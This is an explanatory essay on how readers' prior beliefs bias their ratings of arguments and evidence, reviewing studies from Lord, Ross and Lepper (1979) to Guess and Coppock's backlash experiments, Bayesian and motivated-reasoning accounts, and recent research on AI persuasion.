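# How audience background and prior beliefs shape judgements of argument persuasiveness, and what this means for persuasive AI

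## What persuasiveness is and how it is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do with a message. People who read the same message often disagree about how strong it is. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied this disagreement for decades, and computer scientists joined them when AI systems began to write persuasive text. They want to know what causes the disagreement, how much of it is bias, and whether a persuader can make use of knowing something about the reader.

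Two people, Maria and Tom, might read an argument that the government should raise taxes because doing so would reduce inequality. Maria cares a lot about inequality and rates the argument 9 out of 10. Tom thinks people have a right to spend their money as they wish and rates it 3. Before and after they read it, a researcher asks them how much they agree that taxes should rise, on a scale from 0 to 100. Maria answers 90 both times, while Tom moves from 20 to 26.

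The reader who praised the argument did not change position, although the reader who dismissed it moved a little. The score out of 10 measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how strong or convincing a person says the argument is. Movement on the longer scale is roughly attitude change, but the full definition compares it with the movement of people who never received the message. Maria's and Tom's prior beliefs are what they already thought about taxes and how firmly they thought it. These beliefs probably affected their ratings a lot, since people tend to rate evidence as stronger when it supports their own view, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

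Neither number measures whether the argument is sound, since people can reject a sound argument or be persuaded by an unsound one. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The tax argument rests on the factual premise that higher taxes would reduce inequality, which economists can test. It also needs the unstated premise that reducing inequality matters more than whatever the taxes would cost people. Tom could accept the first premise and reject the second.

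### Strength relative to an audience

The tax example comes from the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, whose *Audiences and Argument Strength* builds a theory on that unstated premise. The theory starts from a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Tom's argument about the right to spend attacks Maria's argument about inequality, and an argument counts as strong if it withstands the attack. Each argument promotes some value. In the simplest version, an audience is an ordering of values from more to less important. An attack fails when the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker. Maria ranks equality above economic freedom, so for her the case for higher taxes survives. Tom ranks them the other way round, so for him the attack succeeds, even if he and Maria agree on every fact.

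Bench-Capon thinks that describing an audience only by how it ranks values is too simple, because people also differ in which authorities they respect and how much risk they accept. Some would rather protect a minor value than promote a major one. The weight a person gives each of these can change from day to day, so on this view an argument's strength depends on both the audience and the occasion. Bench-Capon suggests testing such ideas on *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case in which all nine US Supreme Court justices wrote an opinion. After hearing the same arguments, Justice Marshall held that precedent should give way to changed values, while Chief Justice Burger would have followed an earlier decision regardless of current values.

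The theory can predict which argument an audience will choose only if someone first finds out how the audience ranks its values, by asking about them or by looking at earlier choices. If the ranking is inferred from the choice itself, it explains that choice only after the fact, and a different ranking would have explained the opposite choice just as well. The theory also identifies only which argument wins, not how far Tom moves.

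### Message, audience and source

Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which began this line of research during the Second World War, asked "who said what to whom", and psychologists still divide the factors in persuasion into the source, the message and the audience, including its values. These factors are hard to separate in practice. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022) point out in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* that researchers often see only the outcome, such as whether somebody donated. A refusal may mean that the appeal was poor or that the person was hard to persuade, and researchers need several messages per person and several people per message to tell which. Even then, Kornilova and colleagues treat source and message as a single unit because they see little hope of separating the two in written arguments.

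The best-known account of how the factors work together is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. According to Lumen Learning's textbook page *Attitudes and Persuasion*, a message can persuade by two routes, and the audience's motivation and ability to process it largely determine which. People weigh the arguments on the central route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, on the peripheral route. If Tom has a tax bill due and an hour to spare, he will probably read an article about tax closely, and a flaw in its reasoning will make it much less persuasive to him. On a noisy train, he may notice only that an economist wrote it.

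Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubt that there are two routes to persuasion. In their view, an economist's name and an economist's argument are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from either in the same way. If so, relying on a trusted source is also reasoning, and the interesting question is how good the evidence is.

Audiences differ in personality as well as in belief. Psychologists usually describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and to feel bad). A questionnaire gives each person a score on every trait, and most people score somewhere in the middle. Researchers who want a clear contrast sometimes exclude these people. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*,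 Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) kept only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. This makes an effect easier to see but doesn't show how large it is among ordinary readers.

### The standard experiment

Tom's six points may have nothing to do with the argument. He may have answered carelessly the first time, or guessed what the researcher was hoping for. The usual remedy is a control group. The researcher asks a large number of people for their view, randomly assigns them to receive either the message or something irrelevant, and then asks again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 48 among those who read the message, and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the effect attributed to the message is 5 percentage points (pp), rather than the full 8.

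*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) follows this pattern with British political issues. People stated how far they agreed with a set of political opinions before and after a conversation with an AI system. The effect is the difference between their average final answer and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because people were randomly assigned, the groups started with similar views on average, so the final answers alone are enough to estimate the effect. The earlier answers make the estimate more precise and record each person's prior belief. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month.

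A shift of 5 percentage points is an average, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Everybody may have moved 5 points, or one person in ten may have moved 50 while the rest did not move, and most people who move 5 points stay on the side where they began. Researchers also cannot tell how a message affected a particular person, because they cannot observe what that person would have thought without reading it. For the same reason, they have to compare groups, such as left-wing and right-wing readers, to find a moderator (a trait of the audience that changes how large the effect is). These comparisons can also reveal a crossover interaction, in which one message works best for one group and a different message works best for another.

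Some studies don't use a scale of 0 to 100, and converting their results makes them easier to compare. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin et al., 2017) measured people's stance on a scale from 1 to 5 and counted as entrenched anyone within half a point of either end. Entrenched people shifted by 0.43 on average after reading, and the others by 0.51. The difference is statistically significant and fits the old idea that firm believers are harder to move, but 0.08 on a scale that spans four points is only 2 percentage points. The total shifts compare people with their own earlier answers, so some of that movement could come simply from asking twice.

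### Ratings as a stand-in for attitude change

Persuasiveness ratings are much cheaper to collect than measurements of attitude change because they require only a questionnaire, with no control group or second round of questions. Health agencies and political campaigns often test drafts by asking people which message is most convincing, then run the winner.

A 2018 review by Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, examined whether messages rated as more persuasive also change more minds. It covered 151 pairs of messages for which both ratings and actual effects were available. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between a message's rank by ratings and its rank by effects was −.05, or practically zero. A true hit rate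 of 58% would still be useful to a campaign choosing among hundreds of drafts, but 151 pairs are too few to establish it.

This looks odd beside an older result. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 estimates and found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes. People who rate a message highly do tend to hold the attitude that it recommends. In a later article, O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, shows with invented numbers how both findings can be true. The numbers first illustrate a point about how absorbing a story is, and O'Keefe then applies the same reasoning to ratings. There are three messages, with four readers each:

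| Message | Ratings from its four readers | Persuasion scores of the same readers | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56, 66, 76, 86 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 71 | 63 |
| B | 40, 62, 72, 94 | 40, 62, 72, 94 | 67 | 67 |
| C | 78, 68, 58, 48 | 86, 76, 66, 56 | 63 | 71 |

Across the twelve readers, the correlation is .90. Yet message A has the highest average rating and persuades least, while message C has the lowest and persuades most. The correlation shows that readers who give higher ratings tend to be more persuaded, but not which message is most persuasive. Choosing between drafts therefore requires a comparison of messages.

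Real data need not look like this, but O'Keefe has a plausible explanation for why people's ratings would correlate with their outcomes even when ratings are a poor guide to which messages work better. Ratings may reflect how ready a person already is to change. For example, a smoker who has set a date for quitting might find anti-smoking ads convincing and later quit, while a committed smoker might call the same ads stupid and keep smoking. Ratings would then correlate with quitting even if the ads had no effect. Maria's 9 for the tax argument fits this explanation well.

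Carrella and colleagues, who used ratings to study tailoring (fitting a message to its recipient), present both sides of the dispute over ratings and favour using them, largely because of a trial of vaping-prevention ads. In that trial, 1,514 American adolescents watched either real prevention ads or neutral videos about vaping once a week for three weeks. The real ads got higher ratings and left viewers less open to vaping, and first-week ratings predicted later openness to vaping.

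That is evidence of a link, but weaker evidence than Carrella and colleagues need. Viewers rated how much the videos worried or discouraged them, giving the real ads 3.89 out of 5 and the neutral videos 2.91. Despite that large gap, openness to vaping at the end differed by only 0.18 on a four-point scale. Campaigns also don't have to choose between an ad and a neutral video, so it is more informative to compare the trial's two kinds of real ad, one about damage to health and one about addiction. Viewers rated the health ads clearly higher. Openness to vaping at the end was 2.16 in the health group and 2.21 in the addiction group, a difference in the expected direction but well within the range of chance.

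A better design takes the ratings from one set of people and the outcomes from another, so that the same person's readiness to change cannot affect both. Joseph Cappella and colleagues have done this with tobacco messages and found that one group's average ratings predict other people's responses. O'Keefe objects that in one of these studies each participant saw four ads before stating any intention to quit, so there is no way to tell which ad influenced that intention.

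Carrella and colleagues also argue that their scale goes beyond ratings because it includes items on attitude and intention, such as "Overall, I like this ad". But that item measures a person's opinion of the ad, and someone can like an ad without changing their view of the policy. O'Keefe lists an earlier study by members of the same group, Simchon and colleagues' 2024 work on political ads, among the examples of the mistake. Tailored ads may still change minds, but we can't tell from their higher ratings whether they do.

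Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and his coauthors asked laypeople and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how persuasive 172 campaign messages about 21 political issues would be. The professionals did no better than the laypeople (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024), and neither group did much better than chance (Cosmos, *No-one is good at judging spin*). Predicting other people's reactions is different from rating one's own, but both seem to be weak substitutes for an experiment.

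Attitude change itself is a more reliable substitute for behaviour, which is even harder to measure. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or actions.

There are exceptions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested eight strategies by which an AI system tried to get people to sign a petition. All eight worked. The strategy of giving information about the issue, which had moved attitudes most, did least for signing: it raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 pp, against 23.7 pp for a strategy that could combine all the others. (These percentage points count people who signed, not steps on a scale of agreement.)

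Research on AI persuasion uses a mix of all these outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had to combine studies that recorded attitude change, policy support, intentions, compliance or perceived effectiveness. The researchers took the measure closest to a real change in belief or behaviour from each study, and used ratings only when no other measure was available.

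## Judging evidence by whether it agrees with one's own view

Biased assimilation would explain why Maria, who favours higher taxes, gave the argument for them a 9 and Tom, who opposes them, gave it a 3. But Tom may also just be harsh about every argument he reads. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs readers from both sides and evidence for both sides. If Maria finds the evidence for higher taxes stronger and Tom finds the evidence against them stronger, harshness can't explain the difference. The quality of the evidence can't explain it either, since they both read the same two pieces.

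Maria and Tom also disagreed about taxes before they read anything, and disagreement alone doesn't show that either of them misjudges evidence. If Maria only reads newspapers that favour higher taxes, her confirmation bias affects what she reads rather than how she judges it. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) distinguishes between selective exposure of this kind, selective evaluation and selective memory. Such biases may lead to attitude polarization, in which Maria and Tom see the same evidence and end up further apart than they were.

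### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then picked 48 students with firm and consistent answers, half of them supporters and half opponents. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the rest of the experiment.

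Each student read a card giving the result of a study that Lord and colleagues had made up. The student rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how the result had changed their views of the death penalty and its deterrent effect. Next, the student read about how the researchers had done the study, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. The student rated how well done and how convincing the study was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again reported any change of view. The student then repeated these steps with a second study, which had the opposite result.

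One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. A student might prefer one of these methods for good reasons, so Lord and colleagues varied which method favoured deterrence. Some students saw the comparison of neighbours favour deterrence and the before-and-after comparison go against it, and others saw the reverse.

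In 2014, Guess and Coppock gave nearly identical materials to 118 people online, and the results were very similar:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding that the death penalty deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.00 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.58 | −3.06 |

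The death penalty opponents in the 1979 experiment had a low opinion of both studies, but a much lower opinion of the one that contradicted them. Supporters preferred the study that agreed with them. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become less so.

Lord and colleagues concluded that people's ratings of evidence depend on whether it agrees with their views, and that mixed evidence therefore pushes opposing sides further apart. The ratings directly support the first conclusion. The second relies on students' own reports of how their views changed, and there was no control group to show what students would have reported without reading the studies.

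When the students had seen only the results, both sides reported moving in the same direction. After the study favouring deterrence, supporters reported becoming 1.3 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points, and after the study against it, both groups reported becoming less favourable. The split appeared after they read the details and criticisms, when supporters reported becoming 0.7 points more favourable in response to the study that contradicted them. This suggests that the criticisms helped people dismiss an unwelcome result. In 2014, however, the two sides reported moving apart after seeing the results alone, so the criticisms can't fully explain the split.

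### How prior belief affects the ratings

Lord and colleagues thought that people take evidence that supports their views at face value and look for faults in the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this idea into a testable model, in which reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader rates it without much more thought. If it conflicts with them, the reader searches memory for objections, and any they find lower the rating.

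A simpler explanation is that people know more facts that favour their own side. If so, Tom would think mostly of points against higher taxes whichever argument he read, and about the same number each time. Edwards and Smith's model instead predicts that he will spend longer on Maria's argument than on one he agrees with, and think of more to say about it.

To test this, they asked 112 University of Michigan students for their opinions on a wide range of issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. For example, the argument for abolishing the death penalty was that it risks killing innocent people, and the argument for keeping it was that an executed person cannot commit another crime. The researchers asked the students to rate how well the conclusion followed from the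 premise, and told them that this was different from whether they agreed with the conclusion.

The students mostly failed to judge an argument's strength separately from their own view. On five of the seven issues, they rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. In a second task, they had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions on each issue. Students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more refutations on the same five issues, and significantly more thoughts overall on three of them. Some repeated an objection in different words, even though the instructions asked for distinct arguments.

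The reading times are better evidence for the model than the lists, because they were measured before students rated the arguments. Students wrote the lists afterwards, so some of the objections may be justifications for ratings they had already given. Together, the reading times and the lists make it unlikely that people simply know more facts that support their own side, although a longer reading time doesn't show what someone was thinking.

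The two exceptions were the death sentence for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks for drivers, where students' prior beliefs made no clear difference to their ratings. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students were less familiar with these issues and so less motivated to argue back. The bias also appeared among students with moderate views. Their prior beliefs and ratings were correlated in the expected direction for all 14 arguments, although only four of the correlations were statistically significant.

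In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith studied the role of emotion. They chose 85 Brown University students with similar knowledge of the death penalty and gave them one argument against it. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument much lower than opponents did, and those with strong feelings about the issue rated it lowest. The evidence that emotion widened the gap between the two sides was only suggestive (p = .07). Such an effect would fit motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered partly by the wish to reach a certain conclusion. But Edwards and Smith's model does not require that wish, and they left open whether a motive triggers the search for objections.

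*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same pattern in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and accepted them uncritically, but argued against opposing ones. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they also looked for sources that would confirm their view, which is the confirmation bias in search described above.

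The size of the bias varies a lot with the task. In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, most of the correlations between prior belief and rated argument strength were around .7 on the five issues that showed the effect. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) asked people to interpret tables comparing places with and without stricter rules on carbon emissions. In its first study, the correlation between people's attitude to such rules and the direction in which they misread the tables was only .09. Interpreting a table has a right answer, so it probably leaves less room for opinion than judging an argument's strength. The sample also contained few opponents of stricter rules, which made a difference between the sides harder to detect.

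Recent work mostly assumes that the bias in ratings exists. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) describes it as well established and examines whether it depends on moral conviction. The bias is not necessarily irrational, because someone with good reasons for a belief also has some reason to doubt evidence against it.

### Why biased ratings need not drive people apart

Biased ratings of evidence don't necessarily lead to polarization, although Edwards and Smith called it a logical consequence of them. Suppose Maria supports higher taxes and Tom opposes them. Each reads one study in favour and one against, and thinks the study they agree with is much better. Maria's support might rise 4 points after the first study and fall 2 after the second, while Tom's rises 2 and falls 4, leaving them 4 points further apart. But each might instead move up 3 points and down 3, and finish where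 they started. Their ratings of the studies could be the same in both cases, since a reader can call a study poor and still give it some weight.

In the first case, Maria and Tom polarize even though each of them moves towards the conclusion of every study they read. So mixed evidence can polarize people who never move away from an argument, as long as they move further for evidence that supports their view than for evidence against it.

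The strength of people's bias towards arguments they agree with may matter a great deal. *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* describes a mathematical model in which balanced arguments make people more moderate if this bias is weak, but sharply switch to driving them apart if it is slightly stronger. In the accompanying experiment, 1,078 people stated their attitude before and after reading seven arguments for and seven against a way of producing energy. The estimated bias was weak enough to produce moderation for gas and biomass, but strong enough to produce polarization for coal, solar and wind power. These estimates depend on the model being right, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who read nothing would be, but they are still a reason to doubt that balanced arguments have the same effect on every topic.

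### Asking people whether they changed

The students in 1979 reported how much their own views had changed, which people may be bad at judging. A firm supporter of the death penalty who has just spent half an hour defending it might well say "I'm now more in favour" when their view hasn't changed. It is safer to ask people for their views before and after and take the difference.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which people read essays on two controversial issues. Biased assimilation was substantial and was associated with the attitude change people reported. On capital punishment, the two sides also reported moving further apart. But when Miller and colleagues measured change directly, by comparing people's views before and after reading, they found no polarization. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication of the 1979 experiment that measured change directly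 has found it either.

The direct measure also has a weakness. Experiments like this one recruit people with strong views, and someone who already answers 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 can't move any higher, which could hide some polarization. People in the middle of the scale could still move, though.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people polarize after reading mixed evidence, but not many. They count a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a move from a neutral position to a moderate one. Somebody who has never thought much about the death penalty, for example, may simply be forming an opinion. Their data also suggest that people change their views because they think about the topic, regardless of which evidence they read. If so, even a before-and-after comparison can mislead without a control group.

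Taber and Lodge, who criticised the 1979 self-reports, did find polarization, but only in some groups, most clearly among people with the strongest prior views and the greatest political sophistication. This is the best support for the second conclusion among the older studies, but it has two weaknesses. First, where participants chose their own sources, the two sides did not read the same arguments, so their views could have moved apart without either side judging anything unfairly. Second, when researchers compare many groups, a few are likely to show an effect by chance.

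### Looking for movement away from the evidence

Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments to look for backlash, which occurs when evidence for a policy makes someone less supportive of it, or evidence against the policy makes them more supportive. The effect of the evidence is the difference between the view a person would hold after reading it and the view the same person would hold without it. Guess and Coppock estimated these effects by comparing the average views of randomly assigned groups, separately for people who had started out for and against the policy.

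Their death penalty experiment used the 1979 materials but varied the mixture of evidence. It had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each participant read two reports, and each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, found that it increases crime, or was inconclusive. Some participants therefore read evidence that all pointed one way. This matters because, as *When the Shot Backfires* points out, mixed evidence lets readers pick the half they like, and most people outside research rarely see two rival studies side by side.

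Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved their beliefs towards the evidence. On a scale from 1 to 7, each report in favour of deterrence raised belief in deterrence by an estimated 0.12 among supporters (which could easily be chance) and 0.31 among opponents. Each report against it lowered belief by an estimated 0.36 among supporters and 0.20 among opponents. If anything, each side moved further for reports that contradicted its view, the reverse of what one would expect from the ratings. But supporters had more room to move down the scale and opponents more room to move up, so this asymmetry may not mean much.

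The opponents show most clearly that people's ratings of a report can differ from its effect on their attitudes. Opponents who read one report from each side gave the pro-deterrence report a rating of −1.54 for how convincing it was. Yet in the same experiment, each report of that kind increased opponents' belief in deterrence by about 5 points when the scale is converted to 0–100.

Mixed evidence did not drive supporters and opponents further apart either. People who read one report from each side believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than people who read two inconclusive reports, and the estimated difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents.

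General support for the death penalty was harder to shift than belief in deterrence. Among supporters, each report against deterrence lowered general support by 0.33 points, while reports in favour made almost no difference. Opponents' views barely changed in response to either kind of report. That is reasonable enough, since people can oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to crime rates.

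Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage showed 1,169 people a pair of videos and then asked what the US federal minimum wage should be. The answers were compared with those of people who saw one video from each side:

| Participants' earlier position | After two videos for a higher minimum wage | After two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

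Opponents moved less than supporters, but both moved in the direction of the videos. The $0.60 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The effects had shrunk but were still present at least ten days later.

The third experiment took place in June 2016, during the heated public argument that followed a mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Guess and Coppock showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study, which linked stricter gun laws either to less gun violence or to more. An index of four questions about gun policy hardly changed. Opponents of stricter laws showed no clear change, and supporters clearly changed only when they saw evidence against their view. That evidence reduced the share of them who still supported stricter laws by about 7 percentage points.

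Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The other estimate was tiny and well within the range of chance. Guess and Coppock also separately analysed people with extreme views, Democrats and Republicans, and people who cared a lot about gun control. The one hint of backlash was among people who said gun control was not important to them, the opposite of what theories of backlash predict. It disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

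One result is consistent with polarization. In the minimum wage experiment, people who saw one video from each side, both with older presenters, gave more widely spread answers than people who saw neutral videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 against $2.77). But this could happen without any backlash if some people moved a lot and others hardly moved, and the other three mixed pairs of videos did not spread opinion nearly as much.

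Averages can also hide individuals whose views moved in the opposite direction to the evidence, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. Their participants read calm summaries or watched videos alone, rather than arguing with an opponent who insulted them. Backlash may be more common in such arguments, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Corrections that backfire

The idea that evidence can backfire is older than the 1979 experiment. In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues noticed that a few American voters resented a message and moved in the opposite direction, which they called "boomerangs". The idea became popular again after 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting false claims in mock news articles, including claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, could strengthen the false beliefs.

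Guess and Coppock review other attempts to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire in only one. The evidence of backfire on vaccines is harder to dismiss. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a later experiment found the same with the flu vaccine. So backfire can probably happen, but a persuader has little reason to expect it on an ordinary political issue.

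*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested whether conservatives, or extremists on both sides, are especially rigid in their beliefs. Researchers who disagreed about the answer ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans. Conservatives and extremists updated their beliefs less in response to evidence, but the differences were very small, according to *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025).

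The 1979 conclusion that people on opposite sides rate the same evidence differently has held up well. Guess and Coppock reproduced the effect 35 years later with almost the same numbers. The other conclusion, that mixed evidence generally moves opposing sides further apart, has not held up. It relied largely on people's own reports of how their views had changed. In large experiments with random assignment, both sides usually move a little towards the evidence, even when they call it unconvincing.

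## Bias or reasonable inference from different starting points

When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and each prefer the one that agrees with them, it is tempting to conclude that they believe what they want to believe. The argument for that conclusion goes roughly like this:

1. Two groups read the same evidence, and each rates the evidence for its own side as stronger.
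2. The evidence is identical, so readers who only wanted the truth would rate it identically.
3. So at least one group wanted something besides the truth.
4. The groups differ in what they would like to be true.
5. So their wishes caused the difference in ratings.

Experiments firmly support the first step, but the second is wrong. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, describe a manager who has heard from a dozen people that an employee does poor work. If one more colleague says the employee is excellent, the manager will probably decide that this colleague is a bad judge or saw an unusually good day, even though the thirteenth report is no less reliable on its face than the other twelve. A manager who had heard twelve good reports would find the same colleague convincing, and both managers could be trying only to find the truth.

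The fourth step is true, but it omits that the groups also differ in what they already believe. Their unequal ratings could come from those beliefs, their wishes, or both.

### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule describes how a person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

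The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Both read a study that finds deterrence. They agree that a study like this has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable study always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is equally likely to report either result.

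If the death penalty deters murder, the study had a 75% chance of finding that it does. That is a 50% chance of being reliable plus a 25% chance of being unreliable but right by luck. If the death penalty doesn't deter murder, the study still had a 25% chance of finding that it does. The likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 25 = 3, so Anna and Ben should both multiply their odds that it deters murder by 3.

They should also revise their opinion of the study. Out of 100 studies, Anna expects 50 to be reliable, and 40 of those to find deterrence. She expects 25 of the 50 unreliable ones to find it too. So when she reads a study that finds deterrence, she gives it a 40 in 65 chance of being reliable. Ben also expects 25 unreliable studies to find deterrence, but only 10 reliable ones, so for him the chance is 10 in 35.

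| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Belief after the study that finds deterrence | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Chance that this study is reliable | 62% | 29% |
| Belief after an equally good opposing study as well | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Anna thinks the study is probably sound and Ben thinks it is probably worthless. Yet it shifts Ben's belief by 23 percentage points and Anna's by only 12, because she was already close to certain. The opposing study divides both their odds by 3, which returns their beliefs to where they started. They still disagree about which study is reliable. Anna now gives the first study a 53% chance of being reliable and the second 13%, and Ben gives the reverse.

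Guess and Coppock's participants behaved much like Ben. That doesn't prove people follow Bayes' rule, because they could change their beliefs in the right direction but by too little.

Bayes' rule does forbid counting a belief twice. Suppose Ben marks the study down to 29% because he doubts its conclusion, and then uses this lower figure to decide how much the study should change his mind. This means his doubt reduces the study's influence twice. If Anna and Ben both treat both studies this way, the mixed evidence moves Anna from 0.80 to 0.90 and Ben from 0.20 to 0.10. Lord and colleagues thought their students made this kind of mistake. They objected to using a doubted study to strengthen the belief that caused the doubt. They accepted that people could reasonably doubt a surprising study, and said people should doubt reports of herbal cures for cancer, for example.

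The Bayesian reply has two weak points. First, it takes the starting beliefs as given. If Ben came to doubt deterrence only because his friends did, he can follow the rule perfectly and still be biased. Second, it works best when readers can't see everything that matters about a study, so that the result is evidence about its hidden flaws. Edwards and Smith's students rated how well a conclusion followed from a single premise, and they could see both. Whether a conclusion is true has little to do with whether it follows, so the bias in those ratings is harder to excuse.

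### Belief without a wish

Scientists also rate research by its results. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes a survey that J. J. Koehler reported in 1993. Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar claims, and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, respectively. Most of those who replied judged an invented but typical telepathy experiment. Koehler varied its result and its quality, for example how well it separated the person sending the thoughts from the person receiving them.

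Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result agreed with them. The sceptics did so slightly more, although that difference was only marginally significant. The written comments were mostly negative, and the good experiment did not get significantly fewer negative ones than the bad experiment. The comparison between the groups is weak because there were roughly 110 replies and people chose whether to answer, but the study does show that training in research doesn't remove the effect.

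Parapsychologists presumably want telepathy to exist, so the survey alone can't separate the effect of their beliefs from the effect of their wishes. According to Gerber and Green, Koehler also ran a controlled experiment in which he gave participants beliefs about made-up scientific issues, then asked them to rate studies that supported or contradicted those beliefs. These participants also rated the studies that agreed with them as sounder. Nobody has a political identity or a career invested in a made-up issue, so this is good evidence that prior belief alone can produce biased assimilation. It doesn't rule out that wishes also play a part when people care about the issue.

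### How wishes could affect reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the best-known account of how wishes affect reasoning. Kunda distinguishes the goal of being accurate from directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but the goal affects which memories and rules they use. For example, students who want to believe that they will do well at university may remember their good marks more readily than their bad ones. They don't notice that their search was one-sided, so the conclusion feels objective to them. People who can't find a plausible case accept the unwelcome conclusion.

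Under this theory, too, people can be swayed by evidence they dislike, so it is hard to tell apart from the Bayesian account. Kunda acknowledged that prior belief could explain much of the older evidence. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it. People told they had failed a test were more inclined to call it invalid, but someone with good reason to think they have an ability also has good reason to doubt a test result that indicates they lack it.

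Kunda tried to deal with this problem in her caffeine study. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although men and women presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. This pattern fits well with the idea that wishes affect judgement, because only women who consumed a lot of caffeine and read about a serious risk had much to lose if the article was right. Explaining it by prior belief alone would require some reason why the heavy consumers doubted the serious claim in particular.

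In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda asked people to judge a study showing that caffeine either helped or hindered the progress of a disease. People for whom the result was bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

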